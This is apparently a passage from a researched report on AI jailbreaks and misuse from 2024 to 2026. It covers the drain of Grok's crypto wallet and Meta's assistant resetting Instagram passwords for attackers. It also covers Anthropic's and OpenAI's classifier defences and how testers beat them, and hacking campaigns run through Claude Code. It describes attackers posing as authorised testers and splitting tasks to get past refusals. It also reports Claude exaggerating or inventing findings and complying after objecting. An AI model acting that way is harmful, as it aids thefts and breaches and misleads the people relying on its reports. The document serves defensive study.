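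By May 2026 that block had evidently stopped working. An attacker used a disguised message to make Grok trigger a transfer of DRB from its own wallet. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* puts the loss at roughly $150,000, while the AI Incident Database also lists a report of $200,000. The case is partly a jailbreak, because the attacker was a user of Grok, and partly a prompt injection, because Bankr treated the resulting text as an order from the wallet's owner.

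Who owned the money is unclear. Bankr's founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, said nobody at xAI administered the wallet and whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the wallet. About 80% of the funds were returned, and the rest remained in dispute. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* notes that the recovery depended on people coordinating after the transfer, not on any limit applied before it. According to BeInCrypto, Bankr has since restored a safeguard it had dropped.

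The other loss affected far more people. In March 2026 Meta introduced an AI support assistant that could help people locked out of their Instagram accounts reset their passwords. Attackers asked it to send the reset message for someone else's account to an email address they controlled, and it did. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* names the accounts of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora among the targets.

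The Maine Attorney General's Office, in its *Data Breach Notices* (2026), lists 20,225 people affected. The breach began on 17 April, and Meta discovered it on 31 May. The number of stolen accounts may be lower, because Meta could not rule out that the real owners requested some of the resets. Victims lost control of their accounts, and the attackers could read their private messages, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. Hackers also took over short account names that they claimed were worth more than half a million dollars in total.

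In *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta maintains that the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in separate code, which failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. This explanation is plausible, though it suits Meta. If the assistant had no instruction to refuse such a request, nobody had to defeat a safeguard in the model, and the word "jailbreak" does not fit. Meta switched the tool off, cancelled the outstanding reset links and promised to fix the check before bringing it back. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, users were still reporting lost accounts a day after Meta had declared the problem fixed.

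Outsiders could see the incidents at Bankr and Meta because the transfer from Grok's wallet was public and the hijacked Instagram accounts displayed pro-Iranian images. A manipulated loan, insurance claim or job application would leave much less trace. A lender might record a manipulated loan as an ordinary bad debt, and would have little reason to disclose the manipulation if it found out. The small number of public cases is therefore weak evidence that such manipulation is rare.

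### Why a filter for forbidden topics may miss a bad decision

Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a classifier can often recognise the danger from the text alone. Whether a decision is dangerous usually depends on facts outside the text. For example, the words "renewal approved" are right for one patient but could injure another, and a command telling a robot to drive forward is harmless in an empty yard but could kill someone at a crossing.

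Judging whether a decision was wrong requires facts about the world, such as who owns the account or what the doctor prescribed, and not just a comparison of the response with the request, as in the definition by Xu and colleagues. The conversation may omit those facts or contain the attacker's version of them. A more intelligent classifier would not help much if it read only the same conversation.

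Mindgard's test is a partial exception, because a filter could flag words like "methamphetamine". But a medical assistant has to discuss dangerous drugs and their doses, so such a filter would probably produce many false positives.

Two common reasons to worry less about jailbreaks are also weaker here. The jailbreak tax, the loss of quality in a jailbroken model's output, hardly applies because approving a payment takes only one word or one use of a tool. It also matters less that an attacker could find the same information elsewhere. The person who emptied Grok's wallet needed Grok's authority over the wallet, which a search engine could not have supplied.

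A weak model can be as dangerous as a strong one if a business gives it the same powers. But when criminals use jailbroken agents to break into computer networks, the model's technical skill matters a great deal.

### Would a spending limit or a human signature have helped?

A sceptic could argue that these are faults of business design and have little to do with AI. No sensible dealer would let a new salesperson sell a car for a dollar without asking a manager. After the Instagram thefts, Ian Goldin, a researcher at the security firm Lumen, pointed out to Krebs on Security (2026) that human support staff fall for tricks too. If the objection is right, ordinary controls should have been enough in each case.

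| Case | Spending limit or other fixed rule | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Dealer's chatbot | A minimum price would have blocked a sale, though not the promise | Would have stopped any sale |
| Freysa | A limit would have reduced the payout | Would have prevented it, and ended the game |
| Robots | Speed limits and barred areas would help against some commands | Too slow for every movement |
| Doctronic's Utah system | The drug list and the ban on changing doses already rule out the worst results | Already required in the first phase |
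| Grok's wallet | A limit would have reduced the loss | Would probably have prevented it, if anyone had been responsible for the wallet |
| Instagram accounts | A spending limit is irrelevant, but an email check would have prevented the thefts | Might have helped, but people can be fooled too |

The objection is strong where money is involved. It is weaker for the robots, because a rule would have to cover every situation in which an ordinary movement becomes dangerous. Spending limits catch large transactions, but the damage in the Instagram case came from thousands of password resets, each a small, routine decision. The hackers reported that their method failed on accounts with another ordinary control, a second login check such as a code sent by text message.

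How a business enforces a rule also matters. A user may be able to get a model to ignore a spending limit that is written only in the system prompt, but if separate software enforces the limit, the payment will fail even if the model agrees to it. Pavelle made this argument about Doctronic, whose chatbot supposedly cannot alter the code that checks a prescription. Such rules need maintenance, however, and Bankr lost the money after letting one lapse.

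A more basic problem with human approval is that companies use these systems to save human work. Utah's pilot is designed to reduce the doctors' role in stages. Seven months in, doctors were still reviewing every case, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the second phase, they will review decisions only after the system has issued the prescription, and Doctronic plans to check 10% of cases. In the third, they will check random samples.

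The early results seem to support this plan. Doctors agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. But the doctors relied on information the AI had gathered. If a patient had deceived the system, for example about side effects, the doctors might have read the same false account and approved the renewal. Patients can lie to human doctors too, but those doctors can ask their own questions.

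The doctors also thought the system had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them instead of approving. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, said the company could tune it to approve more. That would help honest patients, some of whom now wait for medicine they need. It could also make the system easier to deceive at the same time as doctors stop checking most of its decisions. Agreement rates from ordinary patients don't measure how much easier. To find out, Utah would have to let testers like Mindgard attack the system that handles the prescriptions.

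## Separate classifiers and the rising cost of an attack, 2025 to January 2026

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI focused their strongest classifiers on subjects where the text itself is dangerous, mainly biological and chemical weapons. These classifiers were much harder to beat than the filters of 2023, but testers still beat them. People therefore began to ask whether a jailbreak existed and also how much work it took.

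### How constitutional classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for defending against universal jailbreaks. The method is named after its "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content the classifiers should allow or block. For chemical weapons, the harmless categories include explaining high-school chemistry, and the harmful ones include purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic's post of the same title (2025) gives another example, in which the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

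The researchers had a helpful-only model write training examples, which consisted of requests in every category with both harmless and harmful answers. They then made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by rewriting some in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added many ordinary requests so that the classifiers would not flag too many harmless ones. When a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

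This training produces an input classifier, which checks the prompt, and an output classifier, which checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the output classifier estimates from the text so far the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate rises above a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic first tested a very strict prototype. Through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, it invited 405 people to look for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. About 183 actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. The participants submitted 113 reports, but no jailbreak got answers to all ten questions with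 even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

Many of the highest-scoring attacks exploited weaknesses in the grading more than weaknesses in the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained very long answers that scored points through their length. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response.

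The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat app, which made it useless as a product. The researchers then built a cheaper version, for chemical weapons only, and gave it many more examples of harmless content. Anthropic tested it with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks, and the classifiers cut the share that worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, it refused about 1.74% of traffic, so part of the drop in refusals came from covering fewer weapons.

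In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make the system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with it and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

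The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real poisoner would have to test it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On its normal service, it could investigate users who kept setting off the classifiers and fix the weaknesses they found. But the participants had only a week, and a hostile government could spend far more than the prize money.

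### The January 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing exposed two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could get a request past the input classifier by scattering it through harmless-looking material. They could also get the model to word its answer so that it looked harmless to an output classifier that checked it without the question.

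Disguises like these often made the model's answers much worse. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. This did little to reassure the researchers, because the difference between the two scores suggested that attackers could find disguises that harmed the answers less.

They replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It resisted attacks better but took 50% more compute to run. To reduce the compute, they first ran a lighter check and passed on only the exchanges that looked suspicious. In the final version, this first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's activations. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute.

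The probe also partly provides the "safety-capability parity" that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt called for in 2023, because it uses the main model's own processing of a message. The probe and the exchange classifier tended to make different mistakes, so the researchers combined their scores.

The table compares the four systems. A high-risk break is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

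| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk breaks found | Customer requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final version. They found only one high-risk break, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that the final version adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

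The cost clearly fell, but the evidence for greater security is weaker than it looks. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four high-risk breaks on average. Even if the final version were no better, testers would have roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The absence of a universal jailbreak is not conclusive either. Nobody in the reward programme found one for the two-stage system, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

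The size of the improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic described the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38 percentage points of 2025. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of the four systems, the rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%.

### OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, from August 2025, describes the same kind of two-stage check for biology that OpenAI later used for Astra. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the slower second model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content, and 64.7% of what it flagged was dangerous. OpenAI accepted more false alarms in order to miss less dangerous content. It also bans users who try to create biological threats and may report extreme cases to the police.

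OpenAI hired 19 people with biology doctorates to look for jailbreaks. In about 380 hours, they reported 46 possible jailbreaks, or one every 8.2 hours. Only three reports contained specific information that OpenAI considered useful for making a weapon, and the company concluded that its monitor would have blocked those.

In a larger test on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan, 277 of 28,367 attempts (0.98%) succeeded. OpenAI examined 60 of the successes and found that the monitor would have stopped 58, while the other two were grading errors. This is encouraging, but an attacker blocked by the monitor would presumably have tried something else. FAR.AI, a research organisation that attacked the system for 80 hours, found a possible way past the monitor, but it made the answers much worse.

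### From ten minutes to seven hours

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had attacked the safeguards of most leading developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that month, states that its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a comparable model without safeguards.

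If every system can be jailbroken, a successful jailbreak doesn't show whether the developer was careless or careful. The institute therefore measured how long its experts took to jailbreak two models released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes because a publicly known technique still worked. The second required a new universal jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort.

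People usually think about security in other fields this way. A safe protects money by making a burglary slow, expensive and risky, although a good enough burglar could open it. ARI's *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* applies the same principle to AI. Delay can also be useful. The institute argues that strong safeguards on the best models can hold back a dangerous use until it becomes cheap and common elsewhere, giving governments and others time to prepare.

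Xander Davies, who works on these tests at the institute, nevertheless called expert time a "pretty rough metric". Davies (2025) added in *State of Jailbreaks* that attackers had become more sophisticated each time defenders made progress. An expert could therefore probably do more in an hour in late 2025 than a year earlier, so the measure may understate how much the safeguards had improved. More seriously, it can also overstate the improvement, because it counts the time needed to discover a jailbreak, and once the discoverer publishes it, the next person may need only minutes. The trend also did not continue smoothly. CNAS reports that official testers were finding universal jailbreaks within hours in 2026.

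The institute also found, in data from a public competition, that differences in models' capability explained only about 10% of the differences in their resistance to attacks. Davies attributes the progress mainly to companies' investment in classifiers and additional training. A more capable model released without that investment is therefore unlikely to be much safer.

### A hundred attempts at 1%

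If a system blocks each attempt with a probability of 99%, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is *1 − 0.99ⁿ*. That is about 18% for 20 attempts and about 63% for 100. Gray Swan's testers achieved a success rate close to 1% against GPT-5.

The company can improve these odds by closing accounts early. If it closes each account after 20 attempts, an attacker with one account has an 18% chance of success instead of 63%. However, an attacker who opens five accounts gets 100 attempts again. On average, an attacker would need five or six accounts to succeed once. Closing accounts is therefore most useful when new ones are hard to get. OpenAI tries to recognise banned users who return, and may ask developers for identity or payment details.

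Real attempts are not independent. People learn from their failures, so the hundredth attempt is often better than the first. In the public challenge, for example, nobody succeeded for five days, and then four participants succeeded in two days.

Repeating an attack can also help less than the formula predicts. If 1% of attackers have a technique that always works and the other 99% have techniques that never do, the average success rate is 1%, but a randomly chosen attacker still has only a 1% chance of success after 100 attempts. If someone then publishes the working technique, everyone can succeed on the first try until the company fixes the weakness. The Gray Swan results look a little like this, since OpenAI could sort the 277 successes into only six groups. For the same reason, one high-risk break in 198,000 attempts does not mean the next attacker needs 198,000 attempts.

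The defender's odds improve when an attacker needs many answers. Sharma and colleagues modelled a weapons project as a series of steps and gave the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each, based on the best tester's results against the prototype. With ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time is *0.6¹⁰*, or about 0.6%. But this calculation also assumes that success at each step is independent of success at the others. A universal jailbreak is dangerous because if it works on the first step, it will probably work on the rest.

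### False alarms in a million requests

Even a low false-positive rate can block many harmless requests when a company has millions of customers. Out of a million harmless requests, a false-positive rate of 44%, equal to the prototype's refusal rate, would block 440,000. A rate of 0.38% would block 3,800, and the final version's 0.05% would block 500. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) describes an academic experiment on a small open-weight model in which the method blocked 78% of jailbreaks and left 94% of harmless prompts undisturbed. At that rate, it would disrupt 60,000 of the million harmless requests.

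Even 500 false alarms may greatly outnumber the real attacks. If ten more requests came from people trying to make a weapon and the classifier caught 95% of them, it would block nine or ten dangerous requests and 500 harmless ones. About 98% of the blocked requests would then be harmless.

False positives limit how quickly a company can close accounts. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a customer who sends 1,000 harmless requests has about a 39% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Banning customers after one alarm would drive away many honest ones. Twenty alarms would be much more suspicious in most accounts, but a toxicologist could easily set off that many through ordinary work.

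The toxicologist's problem hardly shows in an average over all traffic, because most traffic has nothing to do with chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their separate classifiers did. A company can always increase security by accepting more false positives, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it enlarged Fable 5's safety margin.

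### Grok 4, GPT-5 and the subjects left out

While Anthropic and OpenAI were reporting progress, security companies kept jailbreaking new models within days of release. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and within two days the security firm NeuralTrust had jailbroken it through gradual, multi-message conversations. SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release* (2025) gives success rates of 67% for petrol bomb instructions, 50% for methamphetamine and 30% for toxic substances.

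xAI had done less than its competitors to show that the model was safe. It released Grok 4 without a safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out, and the date on xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is six weeks after the release. A forum post by an outside tester, *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), describes simple keyword filters that appeared within a week for some chemical, biological and self-harm requests. They did not stop the tester's methods. By November, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) included a test of an input filter on restricted biology.

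GPT-5 is a harder case for defenders of classifiers, because testers jailbroke it despite OpenAI's heavy investment in its safeguards. The security firm NeuralTrust got it to give instructions for a petrol bomb within a day, according to SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It's 'Nearly Unusable' for Enterprise*. Another security firm, SPLX, tried more than 1,000 hostile prompts. The United Nations University's summary *AI Social Engineering* reports that GPT-5 failed 89% of these tests without protective instructions and 43% with ChatGPT's standard ones.

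These results do not contradict OpenAI's, because a petrol bomb is outside the scope of a biology monitor. NeuralTrust also tested gpt-5-chat, while OpenAI described its monitor as covering gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini. The demonstrations did not show much capability gain, since people were making petrol bombs long before chatbots existed. The OECD's *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, classes the Grok demonstration as an incident with "realized harm" but names no victim.

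Strong protection covered only a few subjects. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Protection also varied by developer, with some recent models taking about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours.

Companies had reasons to start with biology, where misuse could kill a great many people. The UK institute adds that a subject is easier to protect when it has few legitimate uses. Hacking is much harder to protect because so much of it is dual use. When Anthropic later built classifiers for cybersecurity, it published a list of the harms they were and were not designed to prevent. In 2025, criminals working outside biology probably faced defences closer to those that could be broken in ten minutes.

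## Criminal and state use of jailbroken commercial models, 2024 to 2026

In the best-documented cases, most of the criminals and spies lied about who they were, and some used other people's accounts. They did not need techniques as elaborate as those that eventually beat Anthropic's classifiers. Almost everything known about these cases comes from the companies whose models the attackers used or from security firms with a commercial interest, and outsiders can check only some of it.

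### Storm-2139 and the trade in forbidden images

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, they belonged to a network the company calls Storm-2139. Members collected customers' login details from public sources and used them to enter accounts on AI services, including Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft's customers use OpenAI's models. They then altered what the services would do and resold the access, with instructions for making forbidden content such as nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

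The network's "creators" wrote the tools for getting past the safeguards, its "providers" adapted and sold them, often with several tiers of service, and its "users" made the images. A buyer therefore did not need to know how to jailbreak a model. The sender of an anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one of the network's access points had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft published the email without confirming the number.

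Microsoft says the images "required deliberate efforts to bypass our safeguards", which makes this a jailbreak as well as a theft of logins. It sensibly kept the prompts and images out of its court filings to avoid spreading them, but this means outsiders cannot judge how good the safeguards were. When it announced the case, Microsoft also did not say how it had discovered the network, how long that had taken or how many people the images showed.

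The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the network depended on. When the filings became public in January 2025, some members published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and others apparently wrote to the lawyers to blame one another. In February Microsoft named four defendants, whom Claims Journal (2025) places in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. These are Microsoft's allegations in a civil suit, though the members' reactions lend them some support.

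### Extortion through Claude Code

Storm-2139's customers used a model to generate images. By mid-2025 a criminal could have a model carry out much of a break-in, because companies had begun to sell agents that run commands on a computer, such as Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The ransom notes demanded $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and sometimes more. Anthropic did not report whether anyone paid.

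Claude scanned thousands of possible entry points, helped to collect passwords, wrote malware disguised as ordinary software and sorted the stolen files. It also studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that quoted their financial figures.

The criminal falsely told Claude that the work was authorised security testing under contract. A model can't easily reject such a claim, because real testers say the same thing and do much of the same work. But real testers don't write ransom notes, so the claim should have stopped being believable once the work included them. Anthropic did not report whether Claude ever refused, so it is unclear how hard the criminal had to try.

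Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this kind of activity, added another detection method and shared technical details with its partners. It did not explain how it had found the criminal or how quickly. It counted 17 victim organisations in the last month alone, so the ban came too late for many of them.

Anthropic's descriptions of Claude's role have also varied. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, as saying in August that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November, when Anthropic reported a more autonomous case, it wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop" in the earlier one. Both statements could be true if Claude took part in every stage while a person gave the directions.

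### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The November case made AI hacking front-page news. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins but did not name the victims.

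The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless to Claude without the whole plan. A human operator entered a target, and software the group had built around Claude Code assigned the tasks to several copies of Claude. The copies mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data they found by its value to an intelligence service. Humans decided when to start breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take.

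Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up. For instance, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check everything, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

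The false story worked long enough for the hackers to start the campaign, but their sustained activity set off Anthropic's detection systems in mid-September. Over the next ten days the company traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long it went unnoticed. The company later improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began work on a system for spotting autonomous attacks earlier.

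### How autonomous was it?

Many security specialists doubted the 80% to 90% figure or its significance. Anthropic inferred it from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and it covers only the tactical work. People first had to write the software around Claude, which Klein described in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* as the hardest part of the whole system to build. He added that Claude could not go on to the next step until a human had reviewed its list of a target's computers. By "most autonomous", he meant compared with the other misuse Anthropic had seen.

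The Live Science article *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* gives the views of three academics. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found the 90% figure hard to accept and thought existing scripts could have achieved similar savings. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University considered much of the story plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agreed that the attacks were trivial but thought the critics were overlooking the important part, that the AI had largely coordinated them.

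The critics' better argument is that Anthropic published too little evidence. Reports on a break-in usually include indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses and file signatures that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. Anthropic published none. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that defenders could do nothing with the report, and that existing products could already detect the techniques in it. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for coming forward but pointed out that nobody could tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools would have done just as well. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and research labs that have information-sharing agreements with it.

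Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who accused the company of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun was not neutral either, since Meta gave its own models away. But Anthropic had a motive to make the case sound dramatic, because although the story reflected badly on Claude's safeguards, it also advertised that Claude could do the work of a team of hackers.

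The attribution to China relies on similarly private evidence. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known Chinese groups, a list of targets that would suit China's Ministry of State Security, and working hours of nine to six with weekends off and a break on a Chinese holiday. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, wondered why such a group would use an American model whose maker was likely to notice. She suggested that the hackers wanted publicity to send a message to the US government. That is a guess, and the hackers may have chosen Claude Code because they found it the most useful tool.

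None of these objections disproves that the campaign happened. The 80% to 90% figure is best treated as Anthropic's estimate from logs that only it can read. Klein's estimate that the same work would otherwise have taken about ten people is just as hard to check, but it is more useful because it concerns what the attackers gained. Anthropic also concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially attack on this scale, but the campaign is poor evidence for that, since its organisers were skilled enough to build the framework.

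### The breach of Mexican government agencies

A much better documented case came to light a few months later. The Israeli firm Gambit Security was testing new ways of observing hackers when it found material that an attacker had left exposed online, including long conversations with Claude about break-ins at Mexican government bodies. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) contrasts this record with the espionage case, for which Anthropic had published no comparable evidence.

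The attack ran from December 2025 to mid-February 2026, though Gambit first described it as lasting about a month. According to Claims Journal (2026), the victims included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, the governments of Jalisco, Michoacán and Tamaulipas, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility. The attacker took about 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* adds 15.5 million vehicle records and 3.6 million property-owner records. Gambit said it did not yet know what, if anything, the attacker had done with the identities.

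In the conversations, the attacker claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty, in which organisations reward outsiders for reporting security flaws. Claude objected when the instructions included deleting records of the work. "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions," it replied. The attacker stopped arguing and changed approach, and Claude then complied. Getting past the refusals took about 40 minutes. Claude still refused or questioned some requests throughout the campaign, asking for proof of authorisation and declining to write certain tools, but this did not prevent the thefts.

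Gambit attributes about 75% of the remote hacking activity to Claude. Gambit's records contain 1,088 prompts from the attacker and 5,317 commands that the AI carried out, or about five commands per prompt. This saved the attacker a lot of work, but a person was still directing the AI closely. The attacker also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to sort through the stolen data, then used the resulting 2,597 reports, which covered 305 servers, to give Claude its next tasks.

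The industrial security firm Dragos examined more than 350 files from the attack on the water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that Claude was exploring the office network when it recognised a server that might lead to the utility's industrial control systems. The attacker had shown no previous interest in these systems and little knowledge of them. Claude pointed out the server's importance and tried many passwords on it. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems.

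Dragos concluded that Claude had used well-known techniques and had mainly made them faster, producing in hours tools that would normally take days or weeks to develop. This answers part of Easterly's question about what AI adds. The attacker gained speed and knowledge they lacked, rather than a new kind of attack. However, Dragos worked from material that Gambit had collected, so its report is a second analysis of the same evidence.

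Some of the alleged victims dispute Gambit's account. The electoral institute said it had found no breach in recent months, and Jalisco's government denied that anyone had broken into its systems. Gambit's count of affected agencies also changed, from at least ten in an early summary, ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026), to nine in Gambit's full report in April. Gambit published its first findings while announcing that it had raised $61 million from investors, when it stood to benefit from a spectacular case. But Anthropic investigated and confirmed the central point, that the attacker had kept probing Claude until a jailbreak worked.

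Anthropic banned the accounts and said that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, had probes that could disrupt such misuse. It is not clear whether the bans stopped the attack or came after it had ended. OpenAI also banned the attacker's accounts and said its tools had refused requests that broke its rules. That is hard to reconcile with Gambit's finding that ChatGPT advised the attacker on moving through networks and on the likelihood of detection. The thousands of reports are easier to explain, because summarising a server's contents looks much like ordinary office work.

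### Later cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists four of the report's hacking cases.

| Attackers | Targets and losses | Claude's part |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage group with links to Russia | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe; over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency | Ran much of the phishing and rebuilt malware whenever security products detected it |
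| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | Over a terabyte of data from a technology provider; data on about 200 customers of another firm | Nearly all the work in a 34-hour theft of login tokens from more than 40 companies |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations; personal data on students and on citizens of a Southeast Asian country | Searched for unknown flaws in network and security products, with more than a dozen possible finds in a month |
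| A French-speaking activist | 42 political parties, media outlets and other bodies, at least 14 of which the activist entered | Helped to develop the attacks and a site for looking up political opponents' personal details |

These cases are stronger evidence for Anthropic's claim about less experienced attackers. Anyone could now download frameworks much like the one the Chinese group had to build in 2025, and several of the attackers used them. The activist seems to have worked alone. But the two students were not beginners, since they were skilled enough to find unknown flaws in security products and one had been an intern at a security company.

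Anthropic cautioned that the attacks were not fully autonomous, since humans still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Several of the most serious break-ins were in operations where a person directed every step. Autonomy lets one attacker handle more victims at lower cost, but it does not by itself make each break-in more serious.

Stolen access had become much more important since Storm-2139. For a month, the activist used only stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a customer's account. One attacker in the ShinyHunters cases used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The victim pays for such attacks, and they appear in the provider's records as the victim's own activity, so banning the attacker's account has no effect. Another group sold "discounted Claude access" that secretly connected buyers to a different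 company's model, and also stole their Anthropic logins.

A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt to reach it failed. Anthropic found no cases of hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which had stricter safeguards than the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models used in these cases. This finding covers only misuse that Anthropic detected.

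Press coverage, including CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, largely repeated Anthropic's account. The evidence is better than it was in November 2025, because this time Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several cases, and Microsoft had also described one of the Russian group's methods in July. But for most of the hacking cases, Anthropic did not say when it first noticed the attackers or how long it took to stop them.

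### Defeated safeguards and safeguards that never reacted

Anthropic also revealed little in September about how the hackers got Claude to cooperate. It wrote that persistent attackers constantly test its safeguards. But in most cases, a reader cannot tell whether the attacker got around a refusal, which would clearly be a jailbreak, or made requests in which nothing looked wrong, which might not be.

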